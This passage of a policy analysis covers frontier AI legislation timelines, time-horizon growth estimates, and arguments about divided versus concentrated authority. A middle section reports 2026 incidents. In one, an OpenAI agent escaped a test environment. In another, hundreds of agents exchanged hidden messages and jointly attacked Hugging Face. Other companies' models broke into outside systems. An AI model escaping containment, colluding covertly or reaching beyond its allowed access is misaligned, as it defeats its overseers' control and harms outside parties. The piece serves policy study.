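| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | June 2025 | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | 2025–26 session | By June 2026 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
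| FRONTIER Act | 23 July 2026 | Not by 4 December 2026 | | | |

The next table divides each delay into bargaining (from introduction to signature), preparation time that legislators wrote into the law, and later postponement.

| | Bargaining | Preparation | Postponement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | 38 months | 14 months to the first duty, then 12 more to enforcement | None |
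| California, from S.B. 1047 to S.B. 53 | 20 months | 3 months | None |
| New York RAISE Act | About 9 months | About 3 months in the text first passed | About 9 months |
| Illinois S.B. 315 | Within one two-year session | 6 months, or 18 for frameworks and audits | None so far |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 4 months so far | | |

Veto points clearly cause only one part of the delay, the time spent bargaining, and not all of that. The EU's 38 months of lawmaking include two years in which hardly anyone was bargaining over general-purpose models. Counted from June 2023, when the European Parliament adopted duties for the models behind chatbots, the bargaining took 12 months.

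The California Senate passed S.B. 1047 on 21 May 2024, according to Foley & Lardner (2024), 104 days after Scott Wiener introduced it. Both chambers had agreed on a final text by day 204. Governor Newsom then vetoed it and promised to work with legislators and outside experts on new rules, as Crowell & Moring's *Gov. Newsom Vetoes AI Bill* (2024) reports. Most California statutes take effect on the January after the governor signs them, so S.B. 1047 would have applied from 1 January 2025. The veto therefore delayed California's first frontier AI duties by a year and made them much lighter.

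New York's postponement is harder to classify. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have taken effect 90 days after signature, but the amendments Hochul negotiated moved the date to January 2027. Her veto power probably caused that delay too.

Congress's calendar also delays bills, even when no one is blocking them. WLRN reported that the House would leave after the week of 14 September and not return until after the midterms. That recess covers at least 46 of the 134 days between the FRONTIER Act's introduction and 4 December. Counting from introduction understates the lag, since the bill came more than three years after OpenAI released GPT-4.

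### What 23 months means in AI progress

To compare these delays with AI progress, we can use estimates from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model successfully completes in half of its attempts. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve to the model's success rate. The curve can be written as p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b), where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon (the human time at which p is one half), and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and b is 1, the model completes 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

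METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and faster since 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic later put the doubling time at about four months. Over the 23 months from S.B. 1047's introduction to the day S.B. 53 took effect, the horizon would grow about 54-fold (2^(23/4)) at the faster rate and about 10-fold (2^(23/7)) at the slower one.

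| Delay | Growth if the horizon doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Whole California route, 23 months | 54-fold | 10-fold |
| Bargaining, 20 months | 32-fold | 7-fold |
| Preparation, 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| The year added by the veto | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |

The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's own estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days, which would make the increase over 23 months more than 200-fold. Its measurements of individual models imply slower growth. The horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. That is a doubling about every five months, or roughly a 24-fold increase over 23 months.

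None of these figures measures risk. A model that can finish a task 54 times as long isn't 54 times as dangerous, because harm also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how well potential targets defend themselves. A model that succeeds half the time may be useless to a company that needs reliable work but good enough for an attacker who can try again. METR's tasks also have clear scoring rules, which much real work lacks.

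The measure is least reliable for the newest models. METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Few of those tasks take a person that long, so when a model passes nearly all of them, METR has little evidence of where it would start to fail. Claude Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours by the spring of 2026, so we can't use the same calculation to estimate how far the frontier will have moved by the time New York's and Illinois's laws take effect.

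### Did the 2026 incidents break the deadlock?

In theory, a shock can end a long stalemate by convincing legislators that existing rules achieve less than they had thought. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in without knowing who was behind it. On 21 July, OpenAI admitted that an agent running on its models had escaped a test environment and that the company had intentionally left safeguards off for the test, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

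METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, later investigated. According to *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), they found that about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged hidden messages and attacked together. Over the following weeks, Anthropic and Google disclosed that their models had also broken into or probed outside systems.

The table counts from OpenAI's admission. "Binding" marks acts that someone outside the government had to obey.

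| | Companies | States | Congress | White House and agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 30 days (20 August) | Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests | Attorneys general began to act in August (next row) | Members introduced the Secure AI Development Act, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | The White House reportedly sent developers draft voluntary testing standards |
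| Within 60 days (19 September) | OpenAI halted a major training run and tightened the isolation of its tests. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access from inside the companies | Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records and stop similar tests. Alabama's subpoenaed it (binding). California created its registry of AI auditors (binding on auditors) | Twenty House Democrats asked for open hearings with AI chief executives | The White House reportedly finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it |
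| Within 120 days (18 November) | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models and shelved one release | Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI over ChatGPT's safety on 14 October, and Texas sued on 23 October | The Senate left for the elections without advancing an AI package | Trump signed the White House Accord and set up the Super Intelligence Force. The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (binding). Three agencies issued voluntary incident practices |

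The subpoenas require companies to hand over records, but don't set rules for containing an agent. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The lawsuits could produce binding orders, but as of late November no court had decided the claims against OpenAI, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). After 120 days, no American legislature appears to have passed a new law on how developers must contain agents during tests.

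Some of the responses would probably have happened without the break-in. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure AI Development Act on the day of OpenAI's admission, so he must have drafted it earlier. Work on the FRONTIER Act and California's auditor registry had also begun before July. But the break-in gave sponsors a new argument. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, cited it as the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

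The AI Kill Switch Act came two days after the admission, but its definitions poorly fit the incident that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but only for systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. California's S.B. 53 probably did not cover the attack either, because it makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or injury.

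Companies acted fastest, but they could reverse their decisions just as quickly. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), then paused training again in September after further incidents. Coordinating a slowdown may also be illegal. Lau and colleagues report that four paying users of AI chatbots filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by doing so.

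The incidents drew more members of Congress into the debate but did not settle it. In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model, but only if the model was likely to cause, very soon, casualties or damage on the scale that S.B. 53 calls catastrophic. The draft would also preempt S.B. 53. Lau and colleagues report that safety advocates called it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, and that Anthropic then said it would update the preemption wording and reconsider the risk thresholds. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own framework the same month. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan for federal safety standards, continuous testing and independent audits before release.

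Senators could still make progress on related subjects. On 9 November they voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill with provisions to protect electricity customers from data centres' power costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters in both parties pay electricity bills, whereas the summer's break-ins did little visible harm to most people.

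It may be too early to conclude that the shock failed. Enron's bankruptcy in December 2001 hadn't produced an accounting law after 120 days, either. WorldCom then admitted a larger fraud in June 2002, and President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act 35 days later, when each party controlled one chamber of Congress. The AI incidents may also affect lawmaking through elections. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though data centres may account for much of that.

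The European AI Office had less to negotiate because the EU had passed the necessary law in 2024. The office gained its enforcement powers 12 days after OpenAI's admission and sent its first formal requests for information 22 days later.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why the timing of rules is so difficult in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and users have built so much around it that change is slow and expensive. One of his cases was lead in petrol. By the time the evidence of harm had built up, engine makers and refiners had designed their products around lead.

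California's first attempt shows the problem with early rules. When Wiener introduced S.B. 1047 in February 2024, it was reasonable to expect that the most dangerous models would be the most expensive. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model weakened that assumption less than a year later. The AI Kill Switch Act suggests that even after an accident, legislators can know too little if they write the bill before anyone has investigated.

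Late rules may be more effective for AI than they were for leaded petrol, because a developer that runs a model on its own computers can change or withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did in June. But forcing a developer to do so may become politically harder. Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on 26 October and warned investors that some proposed laws could require the shutdown of frontier systems. Once the shares trade publicly, a strict rule could cost many more people money.

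The dilemma is most severe for open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep. The government can't recall every copy after release, so it has to act beforehand or accept that some copies will remain in use. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly exempts these models, however capable they are. More than 20 companies had urged the administration to preserve access to them, arguing that restrictions would concentrate power in a few developers and hurt small businesses. Officials might wait for proof that a model is harmful, since restrictions would have these effects immediately and the danger from any particular model is uncertain, but by then they couldn't keep it from spreading.

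### When delay buys knowledge

Delay is useful if someone spends the time learning something that could improve the rule, and if any harm in the meantime is small enough to repair. The EU benefited from being slow. If it had quickly passed the 2021 draft, the AI Act would have had no specific duties for general-purpose models. It later postponed the high-risk rules, which also gave the standards bodies time to do some of their overdue work. On 14 October 2026 the EU published the reference to the act's first harmonised standard, which covers how providers manage quality.

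In the year after Newsom's veto, California learned something from his experts' report, but lobbying could explain the lighter duties in S.B. 53 as well as new evidence could. Hochul's six months with the RAISE Act made it easier to comply with both that law and California's, but produced little evidence about which duties work.

After July 2026, Congress learned from METR and Redwood that 95% of the Hugging Face activity came from a model that OpenAI had withheld from release. That is a strong reason to cover models in internal use, which the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't do. The delay will have improved the bill if members add this coverage, but it will have achieved nothing if they pass the same text a year later.

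Waiting to legislate is less useful when other governments keep their work secret. The White House reportedly doesn't intend to publish its testing framework, so other governments and outside researchers will struggle to learn whether it works. Disclosure rules make waiting more useful, because one government can learn from reports made to another. Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, has ordered a plan for AI-related cyber threats. Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026) reports that the state's AI task force will ask companies for the confidential briefings they have given other regulators, including New York's under the RAISE Act and the European AI Office. The RAISE Act's duties were postponed to January 2027, which also delayed what Virginia could learn from them.

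## Is divided authority a safeguard or a source of failure?

Delay hurts people when it holds up a rule they need and protects them when it holds up a harmful one. Defenders of divided authority mostly worry that governments will adopt harmful rules and that officials will abuse their power, while critics mostly worry that governments will fail to adopt needed rules.

### The case for dividing authority

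James Madison published *Federalist 51* in February 1788, while New Yorkers were deciding whether to ratify the US Constitution. He didn't expect powerful officials to restrain themselves, so he argued that each branch of government needs legal means of resisting the others, and that the people in it need personal motives to use them: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He also wanted each branch to depend as little as possible on the others for its pay. Judge Rita Lin could set aside the wider ban on Anthropic without fearing for her job, because a president can't dismiss a federal judge or cut her salary.

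Charles Lindblom thought division could also make policy smarter. In *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959), he argued that nobody can work out all the consequences of a complicated policy in advance, but that almost every interest has some agency or group that looks after it and will object when it sees a consequence others missed. Officials can then adjust to one another without anyone in charge, a process he called partisan mutual adjustment in *The Intelligence of Democracy* (1965). He favoured small steps because people can correct a small mistake before it does lasting damage. American states wrote their frontier AI laws in roughly this way, each copying earlier states' laws and changing a few terms.

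Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied polycentric systems, in which many centres make decisions independently under some shared rules. In the 1970s, she and her colleagues compared small police forces around Indianapolis with the large city force in similar neighbourhoods. Residents served by the small forces generally reported equal or better service. Her later work on other cities produced similar results for patrols, though larger units suited specialised work such as crime laboratories. Testing a frontier model is more like running a crime laboratory than patrolling a street, because it needs rare experts and sometimes classified information. Fifty state testing offices would probably do it worse than one or two national ones. Handling complaints about an insurer's AI system is closer to patrol work.

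*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) extends polycentric governance to AI systems themselves. It treats some advanced systems as a fourth centre of power, alongside people, the state and companies, and proposes checks and balances among all four. The argument is limited to liberal democracies with market economies, so it offers little guidance on China.

Other writers defend division as insurance against a bad government. Asterisk's *AI policy must fail gracefully* applies an engineering principle to AI law: it should keep working under a president who is hostile to it, just as a well-designed aircraft can still land after losing an engine. Under one of the essay's examples, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, an employee who suffered retaliation for reporting a danger would first complain to the Labor Department. If the department didn't reach a final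 decision within 180 days, the employee could go to a federal court. A hostile department could still quickly reject the complaint, but it would have to take a position on the record.

*Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (1986), by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz, gives a more general reason to want such insurance. It finds that the quality of managers varies more over time when a few people control appointments. A very capable leader in a centralised system appoints good people throughout it, and presumably a poor one does similar damage. Someone who fears a terrible government more than they hope for an excellent one should therefore prefer divided authority. Asterisk acknowledges that distributed authority can also slow down a later administration that has good policies.

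### The case for concentrating authority

Alexander Hamilton argued for a single president in *The Federalist 70* (1788), where he called "energy in the executive" essential to good government and to defence against foreign attack. He thought one person could decide faster than a council, keep secrets better, and be held to account more easily. In a passage reprinted in the Bill of Rights Institute's *In His Own Words*, he wrote that someone who holds power alone will be "more narrowly watched and more readily suspected" than several people who share it.

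The accountability argument has some force for AI. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and afterward Congress, the Commerce Department, the FTC and the states could each claim that supervising such tests was someone else's job. Voters would have struggled to prove any of them wrong. But a single official is easier to watch only if the official acts in the open. One department issued the June 2026 export directive, and the public still hasn't seen the evidence behind it. Hamilton counted secrecy among the advantages of a single president, which weakens his argument that one person is easier to watch.

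Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, calls the American system a "vetocracy", in which so many groups can block action that the government can't serve the public. His *Political Order and Political Decay* (2014) argues that the damage goes beyond delay. The US Forest Service began in 1905 as a professional agency with a fairly clear task. Over time, Congress, the courts and interest groups gave it conflicting duties, and it lost much of its independence and competence. CAISI, the federal testing office, could decline similarly. Fukuyama's diagnosis explains less about Britain, which still has no frontier AI statute even though few people there can block a law.

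A more recent objection, which concerns catastrophic risks, is that Lindblom's small steps work only if people survive their mistakes and have time to learn from them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error can't work for dangers that could destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to learn. Mengesha (2026) makes a less extreme version of this argument about AI in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Institutions for nuclear safety and pandemics built up trust and shared procedures over decades of practice. Mengesha expects advanced AI to cause greater harm and leave less time to respond, which would make learning by doing undesirable or impossible.

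Mengesha also cites experiments that cast doubt on mutual adjustment. In these experiments, modeled on climate policy, a group suffers a disaster unless its members together contribute enough to avoid crossing a threshold. When players didn't know where the threshold was, their contributions collapsed, even though everyone wanted to avoid the disaster. Each player had reason to doubt that the others would do enough. Governments and developers are similarly unsure how capable a model has to be before it becomes unacceptably dangerous.

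These are good reasons not to wait for accidents, but they don't show that one body should be in charge. If there is only one chance, the first decision has to be right as well as fast, and a sole decision-maker has nobody to catch its errors. Mengesha instead wants companies and governments to work out their responses in advance, because no single actor has authority over every part of the problem.

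Hamilton didn't want every part of government to act quickly. *Federalist 73* (1788), his defence of the presidential veto, concedes that a veto will sometimes stop good laws. He thought this loss "will be amply compensated by the advantage of preventing a number of bad ones". Whether he was right depends on how many good and bad laws a veto stops and how much each matters.

### Counting missed and mistaken rules

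*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) models this trade-off. It compares market economies with centrally run ones, where firms or bureaus review business projects and accept or reject them. Every reviewer makes mistakes, and the system's errors depend on how it combines the reviewers' decisions. The same arithmetic applies to legislatures that accept or reject rules.

Suppose three reviewers judge each proposed rule independently, and each approves a good rule with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often legislatures get AI rules right.

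If any one approval is enough, a good rule fails only when all three reviewers reject it. This happens with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so 99.2% of good rules pass. A bad rule fails with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, so 65.7% of bad rules pass. If all three must approve, 51.2% of good rules pass (0.8³ = 0.512), as do 2.7% of bad ones (0.3³ = 0.027).

*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) gives a formula for the cases in between. If at least k of n reviewers must approve a proposal and each does so with probability p, the chance that it passes is the sum of C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) for j from k to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j reviewers from n. If at least two of three reviewers must approve, and each approves a good rule with probability 0.8, the rule passes with probability 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 + 0.8³ = 0.896.

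| Approval needed | Good rules that pass | Bad rules that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, acting as the only judge | 80% | 30% |
| Any one of three | 99.2% | 65.7% |
| Two of three | 89.6% | 21.6% |
| All three | 51.2% | 2.7% |

To choose between these arrangements, we need to know the cost of each error. Let M be the cost of a missed rule and W the cost of a mistaken one, and suppose that good and bad proposals are equally common. The expected costs per proposal are:

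- any one suffices: ½ × (0.008M + 0.657W)
- all must agree: ½ × (0.488M + 0.027W)

"Any one suffices" has the lower expected loss when 0.008M + 0.657W is less than 0.488M + 0.027W. This simplifies to 0.630W < 0.480M, so M must be more than 0.630 ÷ 0.480, or about 1.31, times W.

The 1985 working paper version of the *Architecture* article explains this more intuitively. The two arrangements differ only over rules that get mixed reviews, which one arrangement adopts and the other rejects. In the example, 48% of good rules and 63% of bad rules get mixed reviews, so bad rules outnumber good ones in the disputed group. Adopting the whole group makes sense only if missing a good rule is harmful enough to outweigh the greater number of bad ones.

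The answer also depends on what share of the proposals are good. If only a quarter are good, there are three bad proposals for every good one, and the break-even ratio triples to about 3.9. This could easily happen early in a technology's life because, as Collingridge's dilemma suggests, legislators don't yet know what harm they are trying to prevent. If three-quarters are good, the ratio falls to about 0.44, and requiring unanimity is worthwhile only when a mistaken rule does more than twice as much harm as a missed one.

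With equal numbers of good and bad proposals, majority approval by two out of three reviewers is the best rule whenever missing a good rule does between about 0.49 and 4.6 times as much harm as adopting a bad one. Near the break-even point of 1.31, even a single reviewer does better than both extremes. Few American arrangements for AI work like a majority of independent institutions. For example, the House and the president together can't outvote the Senate. The EU's Council comes closer, since several governments have to join together to block a law.

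### Series, parallel and the power of a veto

Sah and Stiglitz use "polyarchy" in the economists' sense, to mean a system in which any one unit's approval is enough, and "hierarchy" to mean one in which all units must approve. They prove that if each unit in a polyarchy has a veto instead of the power to approve, the system makes the same decisions as a hierarchy. Congress and the president are independent of one another, but each can block a bill, so they make the errors of a hierarchy when it comes to statutes.

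Approvals given in sequence also take longer. Sah and Stiglitz suggest in their 1988 article that a committee whose members vote at the same time loses the least time, and a hierarchy loses the most. The percentages above don't include this delay, so they understate the disadvantage of requiring everyone's agreement when the technology is changing fast.

Reviewers may also change their standards to suit the system. A reviewer has more reason to be strict when their approval is final than when they expect others to check the decision. Sah and Stiglitz find that independent firms therefore set a higher bar than bureaus that review in sequence. A House member can vote for a doubtful bill and trust the Senate to stop it, but a governor deciding whether to sign the bill usually has no later reviewer to rely on.

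With fixed standards, requiring agreement does better when the set of proposals is poor. This can reverse when reviewers set their own standards. In an example where they do so and good and bad projects have equal stakes, Sah and Stiglitz find that "any one suffices" does better when fewer than half the proposals are good. Reviewers become strict when most proposals are bad, and a rejected good proposal still gets a second chance. The figure of 1.31 therefore illustrates the trade-off and shouldn't guide policy by itself.

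### Applying the model to each decision

The United States requires different numbers of approvals for different AI decisions, so no single verdict on divided authority fits them all.

| Decision | Whose approval it needs | More likely error | How hard it is to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive federal statute | Both chambers, usually with 60 senators, and the president | Missed rule | Hard, because repeal needs the same approvals |
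| State frontier law | One legislature and its governor | Mistaken rule | Fairly easy for that state to amend |
| Emergency export restriction | One federal department | Mistaken restriction | Easy for the department, hard for the company |
| Release of a model | One developer | Harmful release | Easy if the developer runs the model itself, impossible if others have downloaded its weights |

Gridlock makes federal statutes hard to pass and mistaken ones hard to repeal. Mistakes can therefore do more harm, which gives legislators a reason to be cautious. That reason doesn't justify every obstacle to passing laws in Congress, however. A legislature could require broad agreement for permanent rules and less agreement for rules that expire.

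If each of the fifty states has only an independent 5% chance of adopting some bad rule, the chance that at least one adopts it is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. Most such mistakes would affect only the state that made them, though a state law on frontier AI can also affect customers elsewhere.

The same arithmetic is more worrying for model releases. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They imagine scientists who have accidentally created an airborne strain of HIV and must decide whether to publish. If each of them can publish alone, the most optimistic scientist decides for everyone. Even if all of them are careful and well-meaning, at least one is more likely to underestimate the danger as the number who can act grows.

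Suppose releasing a certain model would have a true value of −1, counting all its benefits and harms. Each developer estimates that value with an independent, normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if its estimate is above zero. A lone developer wrongly releases the model about 16% of the time. If five developers have similar models, the chance that at least one releases is 1 − 0.84^5, or about 58%. To bring that back to 16%, each of the five would have to release only if its estimate was above roughly 0.8.

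Commercial pressure discourages such caution, because a developer that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Sah and Stiglitz noticed a milder version of this problem among firms that review projects independently, where nobody is responsible for the system's overall result. A developer is also a worse judge than the reviewers in their model, because it earns the revenue from a release while other people bear much of the harm.

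Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg discuss remedies that include talking the decision through as a group and deferring to what the group as a whole would decide. Either would require AI developers to share sensitive information, which the antitrust suit over their promises to slow down may discourage. The unilateralist's curse also affects collective restraint. If a pause works only when all five developers join, a single developer that wrongly thinks it unnecessary can defeat it.

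Together, these arrangements lean towards releasing models. A dangerous model reaches the public if one developer makes a mistake, while a federal rule against releasing it fails if anyone whose approval it needs objects. This is sensible if harmful releases are rare and easy to reverse, since it gives useful products many chances to appear. If some releases could cause a catastrophe, it is close to the opposite of what is needed. Emergency powers partly make up for this by letting one department stop a release, but that department could issue mistaken or vindictive orders.

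### When reviewers make the same mistakes

All these calculations assume that the reviewers judge independently, as Sah and Stiglitz openly state. This assumption fits AI law poorly because the frontier acts in California, New York and Illinois share much of their wording. An error in the shared text will appear in all three states.

Suppose that, half the time, the second and third reviewers in the example copy the first instead of judging independently. If one approval is enough, the share of good rules that pass falls from 99.2% to 89.6%, and the share of bad rules that pass falls from 65.7% to 47.9%. If all three must approve, the share rises from 51.2% to 65.6% for good rules and from 2.7% to 16.4% for bad ones. Copying therefore weakens both the second chance that many independent states give a good rule and the protection that many vetoes give against a bad one. If the second and third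 reviewers always copy the first, the results are the same as with a single reviewer.

In this version the break-even ratio stays at 1.31, because copying reduces the differences for good and bad rules by the same proportion. Shared lobbying may affect good and bad rules unequally. If the same companies oppose the same costly but useful rule in every state, reviewers may wrongly reject good rules together while still judging bad ones separately. With half the judgements on good rules shared and none on bad ones, "any one suffices" gains only 24 percentage points on good rules and still loses 63 on bad ones. The break-even ratio doubles to about 2.6, so having many authorities is less valuable when one campaign can sway all of them.

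Copying another state's law can be sensible, because a state that waits to see how the law works and then adopts the good parts is better informed than the first state was. Illinois had little chance to do this, since S.B. 53 had been in force for only about six months when Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois act. Governments that write different laws can still make the same mistakes if they all rely on developers' accounts of their models or on the same few outside evaluators. Two legislatures that use different tests might protect the public better than five that use the same one.

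### Redundancy and the *Challenger* disaster

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau argued that overlapping agencies can make government more reliable. Administrative reformers had long treated such overlap as waste. Engineers install backup systems because a machine with several fallible parts can be more reliable than any one of them. If two independent alarms each miss one fire in ten, together they will miss only one in a hundred. Landau saw the US Constitution's separation of powers and federalism as similar backups.

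Jonathan Bendor developed the argument in *Parallel Systems* (1985), which combines formal models with studies of public transport planning in three American metropolitan areas. He showed that backups don't have to be fully independent to be useful. Two agencies do better than one as long as they don't always fail together. This makes it easier to defend state regulators that borrow from one another, though an overlap that adds little reliability may not be worth its cost.

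The alarms are a favourable example because a false alarm does little harm. C. F. Larry Heimann's *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993) extends Landau's theory to cases in which both kinds of error are serious. NASA can err by launching an unsafe spacecraft or by holding back a safe one. If several officials must all approve a launch, unsafe launches become less likely but needless delays become more likely. If any one of them can approve it alone, the reverse happens. Adding another official can therefore make an agency more or less reliable, depending on whether every official must approve or any one can, and on which error matters more.

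The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its seven crew members. Heimann found that NASA's structure had changed since the Apollo programme in ways that made an unsafe launch more likely, at a time when the agency was under pressure to cut costs and keep to a schedule. After the disaster, NASA strengthened its safety checks, which made unsafe launches less likely but unnecessary postponements more likely. Politicians punish an agency for the error they saw most recently, so the agency tends to guard against that error.

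NASA's procedures called for a series of reviews before the Challenger launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned the night before that cold weather could stop the rubber seals from working. Their managers overruled them, and the most senior launch officials never heard about the dispute. Several approvals provide little protection if the later reviewers see only what the earlier ones pass on. An auditor of a frontier developer could have the same problem if the company decides which test results to share. The Illinois act partly guards against this by entitling the auditor to unredacted documents.

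One case can't prove a general theory, and delaying a shuttle launch differs from delaying an AI law. NASA knew the consequences of postponing a launch for a week, but nobody can say exactly what the consequences of a year without a frontier AI statute are. No AI accident has shown as clearly as *Challenger* did which error is worse.

### Industry influence

Divided authority helps an industry block a rule when several institutions must all approve it, but not when any one of them can adopt it alone. Suppose an industry has an independent 50% chance of winning over each institution. If a rule needs approval from three institutions, the industry can block it by winning over just one, and its chance of doing so is 87.5% (1 − 0.5³). If any of three states can adopt the rule alone, the industry has to win over all three, and its chance falls to 12.5%. The industry also loses this blocking advantage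 when it wants Congress to act, as with preemption, because it then needs approval from every institution involved.

This helps explain why a company might spend heavily on preemption even if the chance of success is low. One victory in Congress would end the need to win in state after state, and a single friendly veto player could then protect it. MacCleery (2026), in *America’s AI Governance Crisis Is a Democracy Crisis*, calls this "preemption as a weapon". She compares it to earlier campaigns by the tobacco industry and the gun lobby, which complained about a patchwork of state laws while ensuring that the federal replacement did little. MacCleery works for UnidosUS, a civil rights group, and is openly arguing a case, but her description of the March 2026 White House framework is fair, since that document offered no comparable federal duties on frontier developers.

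Small venues can also be easier for an industry to influence. Madison argued in *Federalist 10* (1787) that a faction can dominate a small society more easily than a large one, because a large one contains more rival interests. State legislatures also have fewer technical staff than Congress, and a large company can afford lobbyists in every state capital, while most consumer groups can't. MacCleery reports that more than 150 industry lobbyists apparently worked to weaken Colorado's AI Act. By contrast, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort show in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior* (1999) that dividing powers between regulators who each have only part of the information about a company can make it harder for the company to collude with them. Their reasoning applies better to agencies that supervise the same firm than to states that each write their own law.

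Lindblom became less optimistic about mutual adjustment. In *Politics and Markets* (1977), he argued that business has a privileged position because officials depend on it for jobs and growth, so they anticipate its wishes without being lobbied. This pressure may be stronger on states that compete for data centres and company headquarters than on Congress. However, a developer can't escape the frontier acts just by moving its headquarters, since they also cover companies based elsewhere.

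Rival AI companies sometimes fund opposite sides of an election. *The Lever* reports, in an investigation republished by Truthout, that a political committee called Leading the Future has $100 million to promote the AI industry's interests. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, in a Democratic primary for a House seat. Public First Action, which has received $40 million from Anthropic, spent $12 million supporting him. But the two companies agree on other matters, such as building more data centres, and voters who disagree with both have no comparable source of money.

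Donations are weak evidence that a politician has changed sides, because donors often support people who already agree with them. Truthout reports that all five members of the House Democrats' AI commission received outsized support from AI-linked committees, executives or investors. Public First Action spent $1.6 million helping one co-chair, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, and Leading the Future endorsed another, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. Yet the commission's co-chairs rejected the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which several business groups had welcomed, and Ted Lieu, a commission member, co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. The money may still have influenced them less visibly, for example in which bills they chose not to write.

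The state record is mixed. Colorado and Utah retreated, but Illinois required the outside audits that developers had kept out of the California and New York laws. In Congress, developers could have blocked such a requirement by persuading a single chamber.

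## Ways to keep several authorities and still act in time

Most proposals for faster AI rules would leave Congress, the courts, the agencies and the states in place. They would change what happens when those bodies fail to agree, or let one official make a narrow decision alone. Each design reduces one kind of error but increases another.

| Design | What it changes | Error it reduces | Error it increases | Likely opponents |
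|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ceiling | States can't add duties | Mistaken state rules | Missed rules, if the federal law is weak or dated | Unions, privacy groups, many state legislators |
| Federal floor | States can add duties | Missed rules | Mistaken state rules | Technology trade groups |
| National law copied from state laws | Congress adopts terms that states have already agreed | Missed federal rule | Shared mistakes that no state can correct | States that want stricter rules |
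| Sunset clause | The law lapses unless Congress renews it | Outdated rules | Loss of a good rule by accident | Whoever prefers the law to what would follow it |
| Delegated thresholds | One official can update the law's coverage | Missed updates | Mistaken or political updates | Companies near the line; critics of agency power |
| Licensed auditors | Private experts check developers | Unsafe practices that officials would overlook | False reassurance | Critics of auditors whom companies pay |
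| Routes around an inactive agency | Someone else can act after a deadline | Missed enforcement | Weak or inconsistent cases | Companies; critics of litigation |
| Recognition of foreign tests | One government relies on another's results | Late or missing tests | Mistakes that spread between countries | Officials who distrust foreign tests |

### A stricter state audit under a ceiling and a floor

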